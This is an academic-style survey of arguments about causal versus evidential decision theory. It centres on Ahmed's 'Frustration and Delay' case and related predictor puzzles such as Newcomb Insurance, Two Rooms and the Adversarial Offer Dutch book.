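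Armendt also lets an agent deliberate with Skyrms's model, but his "unadorned" CDT imposes no extra conditions on when to act. If she has to act while p is still 0.7, he tells her to take Box B. He can therefore advise someone who hasn't yet worked out what her preference for Box B implies. This is an advantage, since real deliberation takes time and has to end at some point.

### The tickle defence

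At p = 0.5, an agent who follows CDT is indifferent between the boxes, so something else must determine which one she takes. Ahmed's stipulations require this tie-breaker to select the box that matches her signature 99 times out of 100. A fair coin would match only half the time. A rule such as "take the box on the left" wouldn't work either if she knew she was using it, because she would then know which box she was going to take. The tie-breaker must therefore reliably match her signature without her being able to predict which box it will select.

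The philosopher Ellery Eells gave a reason to doubt that a fully rational agent could be subject to such an influence. His "tickle defence" was meant to show that EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger explains it by imagining an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, she learns nothing more about the million from her choice. Eells thought that an agent's own beliefs and desires could serve the same purpose as the tickle. He argued that an earlier state can influence a rational agent's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the earlier state, and EDT agrees with CDT.

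In Ahmed's case, the argument would remove the correlation between the signature and the tie-breaker. At p = 0.5, the agent knows that she values the boxes equally. If her signature could affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, it couldn't favour either box once they tied. Her chance of choosing the matching box would then be 0.5 instead of 0.99. The cash option would be worth $501,000 and each box $500,000, so CDT would recommend the cash.

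Skyrms objected that deliberation doesn't always remove the correlation, so the tickle defence doesn't always lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she begins undecided, and her choice becomes less informative about the million as she becomes surer of what she will do. At first the correlation is strong, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes more confident of taking it, the correlation weakens until her credence in the million is only 0.001 higher given one box than given two. The options then have equal news value and she stops, almost certain that she will take one box. If she became any more confident, two-boxing would look better and she would move back.

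Huttegger replies that she has stopped too soon, because her choice is still correlated with the million and so she has more to learn from reflecting on her attitudes. He replaces Skyrms's assumption with one on which the correlation continues to weaken until it disappears, and shows that she then becomes certain to take both boxes. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and Huttegger accepts that it doesn't hold for every agent. It holds for an agent who acts with what he calls "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she endorses. It can fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about her decision-making that reflection wouldn't reveal.

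Ahmed's agent at p = 0.5 lacks integrity in this sense, because her signature affects her choice in a way that her beliefs, desires and decision rule don't explain. A causal decision theorist could object that Ahmed's case therefore concerns an agent who isn't fully in control of her choice. But this is awkward for anyone who also uses Newcomb's problem against EDT. Lewis conceded that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge couldn't face Newcomb's problem. He replied to Eells that decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, whose choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires. Ahmed can give the same reply. Huttegger also sees nothing obviously irrational in believing that one is subject to a hidden influence.

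### Picking a box

Joyce says that an agent at a tie "picks" one of several options with equal utility, as people do when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf. He thinks rational deliberation has finished by this point. Schwarz similarly suggests that a process below the level of conscious reasoning may select the act, giving the agent only probabilistic control over what her body does. Schwarz also reports that Frank Arntzenius, another defender of deliberational CDT, seems to think that being undecided is just being uncertain what one will do.

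The agent has to leave her choice to this process because she can't rationally follow through on choosing either box. Suppose she notices that she is about to take Box A. Her credence that she had the A-signature rises to 0.99, so Box A is now worth only $10,000 to her and Box B $990,000. If she starts to take Box B instead, the values reverse. Joyce allows her to carry on with her pick because she is no longer choosing on the basis of utility.

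Gallow finds this hard to accept. He discusses a choice between two vials, where a predictor has probably poisoned the one he expected the agent to drink. Joyce's theory permits her to pick a vial, although her pick is still correlated with the poison. If she were deciding whether to let herself pick later, that correlation would be a reason against doing so under CDT. Gallow can't see why it isn't also a reason against picking now, since in both cases the picking happens after rational deliberation has ended.

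His objection also applies to Ahmed's case, where letting the picking process choose now is worth only $10,000, the same as "decline" when it counts as a single option. Joyce can reply that the agent's options are Box A and Box B, and that she still gives each an even chance of holding the million. This reply preserves CDT's verdict, but the agent must then value each box at $500,000 while expecting the process that selects between them to leave her with nothing.

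## Why a choice now and the same choice later are valued differently

At p = 0.5, CDT values taking either of Ahmed's boxes now at $500,000. If the agent takes the $1,000 first, she will face the same two boxes in five minutes, with the same desires and the same beliefs about where the million is. Yet CDT values this option at only $11,000, and it is hard to see why waiting would cost her the other $489,000.

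In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed turns this puzzle into an objection to his own calculation. The objector thinks he must have misunderstood what CDT recommends:

1. Taking the $1,000 tells the agent nothing about her signature: Cr(H_A | X) = Cr(H_A).
2. So after taking it she will have the same beliefs as now about where the million is.
3. CDT ranks the boxes by those beliefs, so it will recommend the same box in five minutes as it does now.
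4. If that is Box B, the only effect of taking the cash first is that she gets Box B and an extra $1,000.
5. So CDT prefers taking the cash to taking Box B now.

If p is 0.5, CDT recommends neither box over the other. But each box will still be worth $500,000 to her after she takes the cash, so the objector values X at $501,000.

### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed accepts the first three steps. He also agrees that CDT would rank "the cash and then Box B" above taking either box now, if that were a present option. But the agent can only take the cash and leave the choice of box to her later self, whom she cannot bind.

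To value X, she therefore has to predict which box she will pick later, and she expects to pick the empty one. So X is worth little more than the cash, while taking at least one of the boxes now is worth $500,000 or more.

The objector's fourth step assumes that the agent will follow CDT's recommendation in five minutes. As the previous section explained, an agent who accepts c can't be certain of that when p differs from 0.5. So the objection has to rely on the case where p is 0.5. There it assumes that if each box will be worth $500,000 to her when she chooses, reaching that choice is worth $500,000 to her now. This would be right if her later choice were no evidence of where the million is, but with c = 0.99 it is strong evidence that the box she chose is empty.

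### What a box is worth in five minutes

Ahmed supports his reply with a principle from Joyce. An agent's future acts aren't among her current options, so CDT treats them as possible results of what she does now. In the passage Ahmed quotes, Joyce writes that "CDT assesses future acts using their current news values".

With c = 0.99 and p = 0.5, Box A is worth $500,000 if she takes it now. Its value as a later choice depends on how likely it is to hold the million given that she will take it. Suppose 200 people take the cash, 100 with each signature. On average, 99 people with the A-signature and one with the B-signature then take Box A, and only the one with the B-signature finds the million. As a later choice, Box A is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and so is Box B. Adding the cash makes either continuation worth $11,000, which is also the value of X.

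When the five minutes are up, Box A becomes a present option and its causal utility returns to $500,000. The agent has learned nothing that would explain the rise, and her estimate of her final winnings is $11,000 both before and after the wait.

CDT gets this result without a special rule for future acts. Spencer shows how it follows from the definition of causal utility in a similar case. Within each dependency hypothesis, he weights every later choice by the agent's credence that she would make it. In Ahmed's case, the same weighting gives X its value of $11,000.

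This way of valuing a later choice makes sense when somebody else will make it. Suppose the organisers had scanned a friend of the agent's instead and put the million in the box the friend was likely to leave. The agent can pick a box herself, or she can accept $1,000 and let the friend pick for her. She should obviously turn down the $1,000, since her own pick has an even chance of winning and the friend's has a 1 per cent chance. CDT values the options in Ahmed's case as if the agent's later self were the friend. But in Ahmed's case the scan also predicts the choice she would make now.

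### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed had already criticised CDT's treatment of later choices in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which contains two puzzles about sequences of choices. The first (pages 201 to 211) concerns Could-Have-Done-Better, the principle that agents should not choose an act they know is worse than an identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences. He then describes Newcomb Insurance, a case in which followers of CDT violate it for sequences.

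The first stage is a Newcomb problem with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. At the second stage, before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

| | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
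|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice, so according to CDT she should bet at the second stage that he was right. Whether she took one box or two, she would have done $50 better in either column by making the other choice and betting that he was wrong, and she knew this before she started. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to accept the principle for single acts either.

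In his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) answers that an agent has direct control over her options in a single decision but only indirect control over a sequence of decisions. On his view, she should evaluate each option against its alternatives, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz similarly compares an agent's future acts to another person's. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Neither player can bring about mutual cooperation alone, so its benefits give neither a reason to cooperate.

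This is a good defence of CDT in Newcomb Insurance, because the agent would have to change both of her choices to reach the better sequence. If she expects to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, changing only her first choice would probably reduce her winnings from $125 to $25. The better sequence also includes a bet that she will later have good reason to reject.

The defence works less well in *Frustration and Delay*. "The cash and then Box A" pays $1,000 more than "Box A now" wherever the million is. The agent can take the plan's first step immediately, and at p = 0.5 CDT will permit the second later.

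Spencer offers a way to test whether the comparison with two people helps. He treats the agent at each stage as a separate player and asks how each player would rank the possible sequences of choices. In a variant of Newcomb Insurance, the players are in a Prisoners' Dilemma, because the second has learned something about the prediction from the first player's choice. Spencer thinks each chooses rationally, although together they lose money. But in his own counterexample to CDT, Two Rooms, the players agree about which sequences are best, so the comparison can't explain why CDT avoids them. The players also agree in Ahmed's case, where both value the cash followed by either box at $501,000 and taking a box at once at $500,000.

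In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow suggests that causalists treat the losses in another sequential case as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". An agent who can't bind herself may ruin herself through a series of rational acts, as a society may through its members' individually rational acts. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that no such tragedy can arise among people who care only about the total good of the group, and that an agent who always wants to maximise her total winnings is like such a group. He thinks the set-up in Gallow's case disfavours followers of CDT, much as Newcomb's problem does. Causalists can't say this about Ahmed's case, because there the organisers fill the boxes by the same rule for people who take the cash and people who decline it.

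### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Schwarz also finds it puzzling that CDT's advice in Newcomb Insurance depends on whether the agent makes the two choices together or separately. The agent learns nothing new about the world between the two stages, and her desires don't change.

He defines a plan as a proposition that specifies an act for each stage. A plan is choosable if the agent could rationally choose it when her options were whole plans. It is implementable if, at each stage, she could rationally choose the act it specifies. One might expect every choosable plan to be implementable.

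Schwarz gives a counterexample by adding a coin to Newcomb Insurance. At the first stage, the agent may toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. The only choosable plan is to toss the coin and then bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. But if she makes the choices one at a time, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends taking one box and then betting that the predictor was right, and she then expects $125. This version, best-equilibrium CDT, limits her to options that have maximal causal utility on the supposition that she chooses them, and recommends the one worth most on that supposition.

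The agent does better without the power to choose a whole plan. With that power she couldn't settle on taking one box, because she would always prefer to take both and reverse her bet. The predictor would know this, so she could no longer be confident that he had left $100. The extra control lets her gain more from whatever is in the box, but having it is evidence that the box contains less.

Schwarz also considers a more permissive version of CDT, on which an agent may choose any option that has maximal causal utility on the supposition that she chooses it. He shows that every choosable plan is implementable on this version, given two assumptions:

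- The agent is never unsure what she would do later if she made a particular choice now.
- If she is certain that she will follow a plan, she is certain that she would complete it if she took its next step.

He says the first assumption can fail when two later options are both choosable and an agent doesn't know which she would pick. The agent in *Frustration and Delay* is similarly uncertain, since at p = 0.5 the boxes tie and she can't tell which one she will take.

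If she could choose among whole plans, she would have four options: Box A now, Box B now, the cash and then Box A, or the cash and then Box B. None of them is choosable. If she settled on the cash and then Box A, for example, she would infer that the million was probably in Box B and prefer to take the cash and then Box B. But she would reach a deliberational equilibrium by dividing her credence equally between the two cash plans. Each would then be worth $501,000, compared with $500,000 for either box now. She would therefore take the cash if she were choosing among plans, but decline it if she were choosing one step at a time.

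This conflict doesn't violate the most popular principle of dynamic consistency. According to Schwarz, the principle requires that if a plan is choosable at the outset, the rest of it remains choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier parts. No plan is choosable in Ahmed's case, so the principle is trivially satisfied. It holds even if we extend it to the plans she might follow while undecided, because CDT rules out her first step but permits her to take either box once she has taken the cash.

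Schwarz's own version of CDT may not recommend declining the cash. He counts a state of indecision as stable only if no option looks better than the state. Ahmed's scan predicts how her indecision will end, so being undecided between the boxes is worth only $10,000, while each box is worth $500,000. Since no option is stable either, the problem has no solution by this test. For a similar problem with symmetrical options, Schwarz is inclined to say that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of them. If he said the same here, CDT would give no recommendation about the $1,000. That is less embarrassing than recommending that she decline it, but it doesn't help her decide.

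### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's other puzzle (pages 226 to 233 of the book) concerns what an agent should expect to do later if she makes a choice now that she doesn't expect to make. In Psycho Insurance, she first decides whether to press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press and earns her $1 if he didn't. She may then bet that he was right, winning 50 cents if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't.

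| | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, and bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press and don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed assumes that she will bet, since she trusts the predictor. Pressing then costs her 50 cents for certain. But if her credence that the predictor expected her to press is above 0.5, not pressing has an even lower causal utility, so under CDT she should press despite the loss.

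Schwarz objects that the agent shouldn't keep this credence as she deliberates. Suppose she starts at 0.7. If she becomes convinced that she shouldn't press, she will expect not to press, and so become confident that the predictor expected this too. On best-equilibrium CDT, she therefore doesn't press, then bets and probably wins 50 cents.

The permissive version seems to let her press. If she is certain that she will press, she expects to lose only 50 cents by pressing, but $1.50 by not pressing and then betting. Schwarz questions whether she would still bet if she didn't press. She is now confident that the predictor expected her to press, so if she imagines not pressing, she may imagine knowing that he was wrong. She would then refuse the bet and break even, so pressing would be the worse choice.

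This escape isn't available in Ahmed's later case, because he stipulates how people behave after taking the cash. Even an agent who never expected to take it knows that if she did, she would have a 0.99 chance of ending up with the empty box.

### If she could commit herself

When the agent values X at $11,000, she treats her later choice as something to plan around. Suppose the organisers also offer her an option XA, "take $1,000, then Box A", which she can't reverse. The scan predicts equally well for people who commit themselves in advance. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, the options are worth:

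| | Causal utility | News value |
|---|---|---|
| A: Box A now | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| B: Box B now | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| X: $1,000, choose later | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| XA: $1,000, then Box A | $501,000 | $11,000 |

XA dominates Box A, since it pays exactly $1,000 more wherever the million is, and it now has the highest causal utility. The objector wanted to give X this same value. The agent could get the same result by taking X and then choosing Box A, but CDT assigns $490,000 more to choosing the box now than to choosing it later.

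Her preference for XA is unstable, because as she grows more confident of taking Box A she also grows more confident that it is empty. XA and Box B tie when:

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p

That makes p = 0.5005, and each option is worth $500,500. CDT then permits her to take either Box A with the cash or Box B without it. This is in effect a case that Ahmed credits to Reed Richter, in which one of two such boxes comes with an extra $1,000. Ahmed says that taking the box with the bonus may seem the only rational choice. He concedes that the other box should arguably look just as good to an agent who thinks it slightly more likely to hold the million.

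If the organisers add a matching option, "take $1,000, then Box B", the two commitments are each worth $501,000 at p = 0.5. CDT then requires her to take the cash. So under CDT she refuses the cash in the original case only because she cannot settle the later choice in advance.

Suppose the organisers remove the options of taking a box at once and charge a fee for committing. Under CDT, she should pay any fee below $490,000 to commit rather than leave the choice open. But her chance of getting the million is 1 per cent whether or not she commits. If the fee were $400,000, 99 out of 100 people who paid it would finish $399,000 in debt. Under EDT, X and both commitments have the same value before the fee, so she should pay nothing.

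Paying could make sense if she were committing to a fair coin toss that the scan couldn't predict. The coin would raise her chance of the million to 50 per cent, so that commitment would be worth $501,000 under both CDT and EDT.

### Present control and present predictability

Nobody seems to have published a reply to *Frustration and Delay*, so the causalist's defence has to come from answers to Ahmed's other cases. The most promising answer, from Weirich and Schwarz, concerns control. The agent can take Box A now by choosing it, but she can't now make herself take it in five minutes, however strongly she intends to. Spencer, who rejects CDT, accepts this point. He says CDT might avoid his counterexample if an agent could choose a whole sequence of acts at once, but he denies that such options exist.

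The point about control answers the objector, because X and XA are different options and CDT can value them differently without contradicting itself. The objector can reply that the scan predicts the agent's present choice just as well as her later one. Whether she takes a box now or waits, she should expect to end up with the empty one, yet CDT counts this only against waiting. *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (Ahmed 2018) blames such results on the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which evidence that an observer can see is either invisible or irrelevant.

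A causalist can answer that being predictable doesn't take away the agent's control. Even if the scan was right about her, she can still take the other box now, which contains the million. But she can't do anything now to ensure that she takes the full box later. The same reasoning leads causalists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

But control doesn't help her much if she doesn't know how to use it. At p = 0.5 she has no idea which box is full, and she expects whichever one she takes to be empty. In the example with the friend, keeping the choice for herself was valuable because nobody had predicted what she would do. In Ahmed's case the organisers have predicted it, so someone who doesn't already accept CDT has little reason to think that choosing now is worth $489,000 more than the cash and a later choice.

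The causalist can still say that other theories have trouble with sequences of choices. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) notes that philosophers have charged both EDT and CDT with dynamic inconsistency. It argues that the assumptions about the agent's beliefs behind these charges raise a similar problem for every decision theory that meets two attractive conditions. If so, dynamic inconsistency in general is a poor reason to prefer EDT. In Ahmed's case at p = 0.5, however, EDT recommends the cash whether the agent chooses a whole plan or one step at a time.

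## Other cases in which causal decision theory predictably loses money

*Frustration and Delay* is one of several cases in which a predictor works against the agent and CDT leads her into a loss she can foresee. Causal decision theorists have replies to the other cases, but some of these replies do not help with the declined $1,000.

### Death in Damascus and the coin

The oldest of these cases is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into the debate. An agent meets Death in the market at Damascus. He is surprised to see her there, and he tells her that they have an appointment tomorrow. He wrote down the place weeks ago, and his appointment book is never wrong. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she is in the city that Death wrote down. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives living a value of 100 and dying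 a value of 0, so the causal utilities are:

U(Damascus) = 100 × Cr(Death in Aleppo)

U(Aleppo) = 100 × Cr(Death in Damascus)

Death's surprise suggests that he expects to meet her in Aleppo, so at first she would rather stay in Damascus. As she becomes more inclined to stay, she becomes more confident that the book lists Damascus, and fleeing looks better. Under CDT, the options tie at 50 when she thinks the book is equally likely to list either city. Under EDT, each city is worth 0, because she expects to meet Death wherever she goes. So both theories leave her indifferent, and she loses nothing by following either.

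In Ahmed's Dicing with Death (2014), the agent can also pay a small fee to let a fair coin choose the city. Death can predict her own choice of city but not how the coin will land. The post *Dicing with death* on Schwarz's blog points out that tossing the coin cuts her chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2.

If the fee is 1 unit of value, the causal utility of the toss is 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49. But U(Damascus) and U(Aleppo) always add up to 100, so at least one city is worth 50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the toss, however small the fee. The evidential utility of the toss is also 49, but that of each city is only 1 if Death is right 99 per cent of the time, so an evidential decision theorist would pay a very large fee.

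Joyce replies that when the agent thinks the two cities equally likely, all three options seem to give her an even chance of living, so she has no reason to pay extra for one of them. Solomon explains this in terms of chances. If she goes to Aleppo, her chance of dying is either 1 or 0, depending on what Death wrote. The coin replaces this unknown chance with 1/2, which helps her if Death is in Aleppo and harms her if he is in Damascus.

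This reply depends on ignoring what her choice reveals. Solomon describes the 1/2 as her credence that she will die conditional on going to Aleppo, but if Death is reliable, that credence is close to 1. Only her unconditional credence that Death is in Aleppo is 1/2, and the two theories disagree about whether she should use it. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* also defends CDT and critically examines two features of the story, Death's extraordinary foresight and the costly coin.

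Even if Joyce is right about the coin, his reply doesn't justify declining $1,000 in *Frustration and Delay*. Ahmed's argument there rests on the premise that an agent shouldn't turn down $1,000 when taking it would only make her richer, and it doesn't require one gamble to be better than another. Joyce's reply might even support taking the cash, since if choosing a box now and choosing one later were equally good gambles, the extra $1,000 would make taking it the better option. CDT avoids this conclusion only by valuing present and future choices differently.

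### A safe option

Borchert and Spencer modify a game from Spencer and Wells called the Frustrater. The agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. If the predictor, also called the Frustrater, expected her to take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

Whatever he predicted, the boxes hold $100 in total. U(A) and U(B) therefore add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and CDT rejects the envelope. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, with his mistakes divided equally between the other two options. The news value of either box is then:

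V(A) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.50

EDT recommends the envelope, which is worth $32.50 more.

Joyce regards this case as equivalent to Dicing with Death. Solomon disagrees, because the coin leaves the agent with an even chance of dying, while the envelope removes all risk. He thinks that people favour the envelope because they are risk-averse, and that a causal decision theorist can be too.

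His argument uses a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. To value an option, the agent starts with its worst possible result. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If she is risk-averse, r(x) might be x², which gives less weight to improvements she isn't sure of. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. Her probability of getting at least $50 from Box A is 0.75, and her probability of getting $100 is 0.25, so its risk-weighted value is:

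50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

She therefore prefers the envelope, although she hasn't used her choice as evidence about the prediction. Solomon doesn't say whether such risk aversion is rational. If it is, causalists can adopt Buchak's theory. Otherwise, they can explain away the appeal of the envelope in the same way as other risk-averse intuitions.

However, risk aversion doesn't explain why the envelope remains attractive when the boxes contain $200. An agent with r(x) = x² then values at least one box at $50 or more whatever her credences, so she rejects the envelope. Borchert and Spencer think that the intuition in favour of the envelope is just as strong in this version. If they are right, the intuition must depend partly on the prediction.

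Risk aversion also fails to rescue CDT in Ahmed's case, because an agent who takes the cash still has to gamble on a box. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, using r(x) = x² reduces the value of each box from $500,000 to $250,000, but it also reduces X from $11,000 to $1,100. To favour the cash, the agent would need a much more extreme function, such as r(x) = x¹⁰, which would also make her prefer $1,000 to an ordinary coin toss for $1,000,000.

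### Two Rooms

Spencer argues against CDT with a two-stage case called Two Rooms. The agent gets $35 if she enters Room 1 and faces the Frustrater if she enters Room 2.

1. A rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum on her (the Guaranteed Principle).
2. Room 2 guarantees $40, because the agent knows that she could take the envelope there. Room 1 forces $35 on her.
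3. So a rational agent prefers Room 2.
4. If CDT is true, a rational agent knows that she always follows it.
5. An agent who knows this prefers Room 1.
6. So CDT is false.

The fifth step holds because she knows that in Room 2 she would take one of the boxes. If the predictor is almost perfect, she expects that box to be empty, so Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her. She may prefer Room 1 even if he is less reliable. In one of Spencer's examples, her credence is 0.4 that each box holds the full $100 and 0.2 that both hold $50. If only one box is full, she has a 0.2 chance of choosing it. The value of Room 2 is then:

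U(Room 2) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

Someone who knows that she follows EDT expects to take the envelope, so she enters Room 2 and gets $40.

Spencer defends the Guaranteed Principle by arguing that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. He accepts that the principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly. If someone knows she will pick an empty box in Room 2, she is right to take the $35 instead. In his view, her mistake is being disposed to pick a box when she faces the Frustrater.

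The argument therefore assumes that the agent knows she will follow CDT in the second room, which Ahmed's argument does not require. A causalist who doubts that agents can know this about themselves could reject Two Rooms and still have no answer to *Frustration and Delay*.

Solomon replies that a risk-averse causalist would take the envelope in Room 2, so she would expect $40 there and go in. But this requires her to be confident that she would take the envelope. If she is certain of it and the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, she is 90 per cent confident that each box holds $50. With r(x) = x², each box is then worth $45.25 to her, so she no longer prefers the envelope.

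Solomon calculates where her deliberation would settle if she kept taking such evidence into account. It settles where all three options tie and her credence that she will take the envelope is about 0.85. If this is also her forecast when she chooses a room, she thinks she has about a 13 per cent chance of getting nothing in Room 2. On the same risk-weighted formula, Room 2 is worth only about $30, so she takes the $35 after all. A risk-averse causalist therefore avoids the problem only if she can expect to take the envelope without treating that expectation as evidence about the boxes.

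For causalists who reject risk aversion, Solomon suggests Gerard Rothfus's version of CDT, in which an agent evaluates whole plans. Such an agent may avoid Room 1, but Spencer would object that the agent can't choose both stages at once.

### Boxes for sale

A follower of CDT who faces the Frustrater usually gets nothing, but she doesn't end up poorer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a case in which she voluntarily loses money to someone else. In this case, the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and both buyer and seller know this.

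Whichever box the buyer chooses, it has a 0.25 probability of containing the $3. The news value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the buyer's credences about the boxes before she takes her choice into account. Since the seller always fills at least one box, her credences that each box is full must add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3, and buying it has a causal utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. So CDT recommends buying a box, even though the expected loss given her choice is 25 cents. Once she has paid, she will agree with the seller that the box is worth less than a dollar.

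The buyer might still be lucky and find $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by extending the case into a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals at different times that the agent accepts but that together guarantee a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.

A buyer who knows she will follow CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. CDT therefore recommends paying $0.20 on Monday, which is the smaller loss. But she could have refused both offers and kept all her money. As in Two Rooms, her first choice depends on what she expects at the second stage. Someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

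The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The causal utility of at least one box is then five cents or more, yet the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

The buyer could protect herself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But CDT never strictly prefers the toss, because the toss can't be worth more than the better box. The seller can also empty both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss of $1, so CDT would recommend against it.

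Some causalists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal utility when the agent is sure she will make it. This requirement doesn't help here, because no option is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better. If she is sure she will buy neither, both probably contain $3, so buying one looks better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version of CDT that tells the buyer to follow on Tuesday the policy she would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the Dutch book, but she still buys a box when the offer has only one stage. This version can also make her choice in Newcomb's problem depend on something trivial. If she had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined her, she would have committed at that point to taking one box, so she follows that policy. Without the peppermint decision, she might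 have no earlier policy to follow.

A more promising change is to let her hold a range of credences about the boxes and choose the option with the best worst case. Under this rule, which can also favour Ahmed's $1,000, she buys nothing. However, the rule still does badly when a prediction works in the agent's favour.

A causalist could instead accept the loss and deny that choices made at different times have to be consistent. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box before the predictor examines the agent, but taking both boxes afterwards. EDT has a similar conflict when both boxes are transparent, since it recommends committing to one box before the agent sees the contents and taking both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that, between the two choices in these cases, the agent either loses her influence over the prediction or learns what is in the boxes.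 Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction. The same is true of the five minutes in Ahmed's case.

### Exploiting the difference between causal utility and news value

Abram Demski has constructed a more general Dutch book, which can apply to any act whose causal utility differs from its news value, provided the agent has positive credence that she will perform it.

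One version adds bets to Death in Damascus. The agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, but she is certain that he will find her. As she chooses a city, she can also pay 1 unit for a bet that pays 3 if she lives. The causal utility of the bet is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she takes it. Right after she chooses, someone offers her 0.5 units in return for a promise to pay 3 if she lives. She is now certain that she will die, so she accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and she loses 0.5 units whatever happens. Even if she foresees the second deal, she takes the first, because she will receive the second offer either way.

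The general version starts before the agent decides. A bookie sells her a bet that takes effect only if she performs a particular act, and he offers to buy it back as she chooses. It can be applied to Box A in Ahmed's case. Suppose that p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, and that she is 50 per cent confident that she will take Box A now. If she takes it and finds it empty, the bet pays her $500,000. If she takes it and finds the million, she has to pay $500,000. The bet has no effect if she does anything else. Before she decides, its value to her is:

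0.5 × (0.99 × 500,000 − 0.01 × 500,000) = 245,000

She therefore pays $2,000 for it. But when she chooses, the bet's expected value under CDT is zero. If she takes Box A, the possible gain and loss cancel out, because her credence is 0.5 that it is empty and 0.5 that it is full. If she takes Box B, the bet is void. The bookie offers her $1,000 for the bet and she accepts, so she loses $1,000 on the two deals whichever box she takes. If she had kept the bet and taken Box A, she would have finished $498,000 richer whether or not the box was empty.

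If she foresaw the offer to buy the bet back, she would know she was going to sell it at a loss, so she wouldn't buy it. The bookie can avoid this by making a second offer whether or not she buys the bet. If she hasn't bought it, he offers her $1,000 to take the other side. Buying the first bet then remains worthwhile for her, as in the version with Death.

The argument works only if she has a positive credence that she will perform the act, because the value of the first bet depends on that credence. If she is certain that she won't perform the act, she won't pay anything for the bet. A causal decision theorist who is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe from the argument. For the same reason, the argument can apply to Ahmed's two boxes but not to the cash, which a follower of CDT is certain to reject.

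Acts with a very small positive credence are harder to assess, as one critic showed with an example about a cosmic ray. The agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. She almost always goes left. A cosmic ray occasionally hits her, which lowers her payoff by 1,000 and can make her go right by mistake. The causal utility of going right is −10, but its news value is about −1,010, because if she goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit her.

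In this example, CDT seems to give the right value for deciding to go right. That decision wouldn't make a ray hit her, so she shouldn't count the 1,000 against it. The news value is so low because she would normally go right only through a malfunction. The difference between the two values is therefore a poor reason to think CDT has gone wrong.

The critic also pointed out that a large bet could make going right her best option. She would then do it deliberately, so it would no longer indicate that a ray had hit her. Demski responds by using very small bets, which lose her less than a millionth of a unit in this case. He accepts that the less probable the act, the smaller the possible loss, and suggests that small losses may matter less. He claims that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree for acts she might really perform, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is correct.

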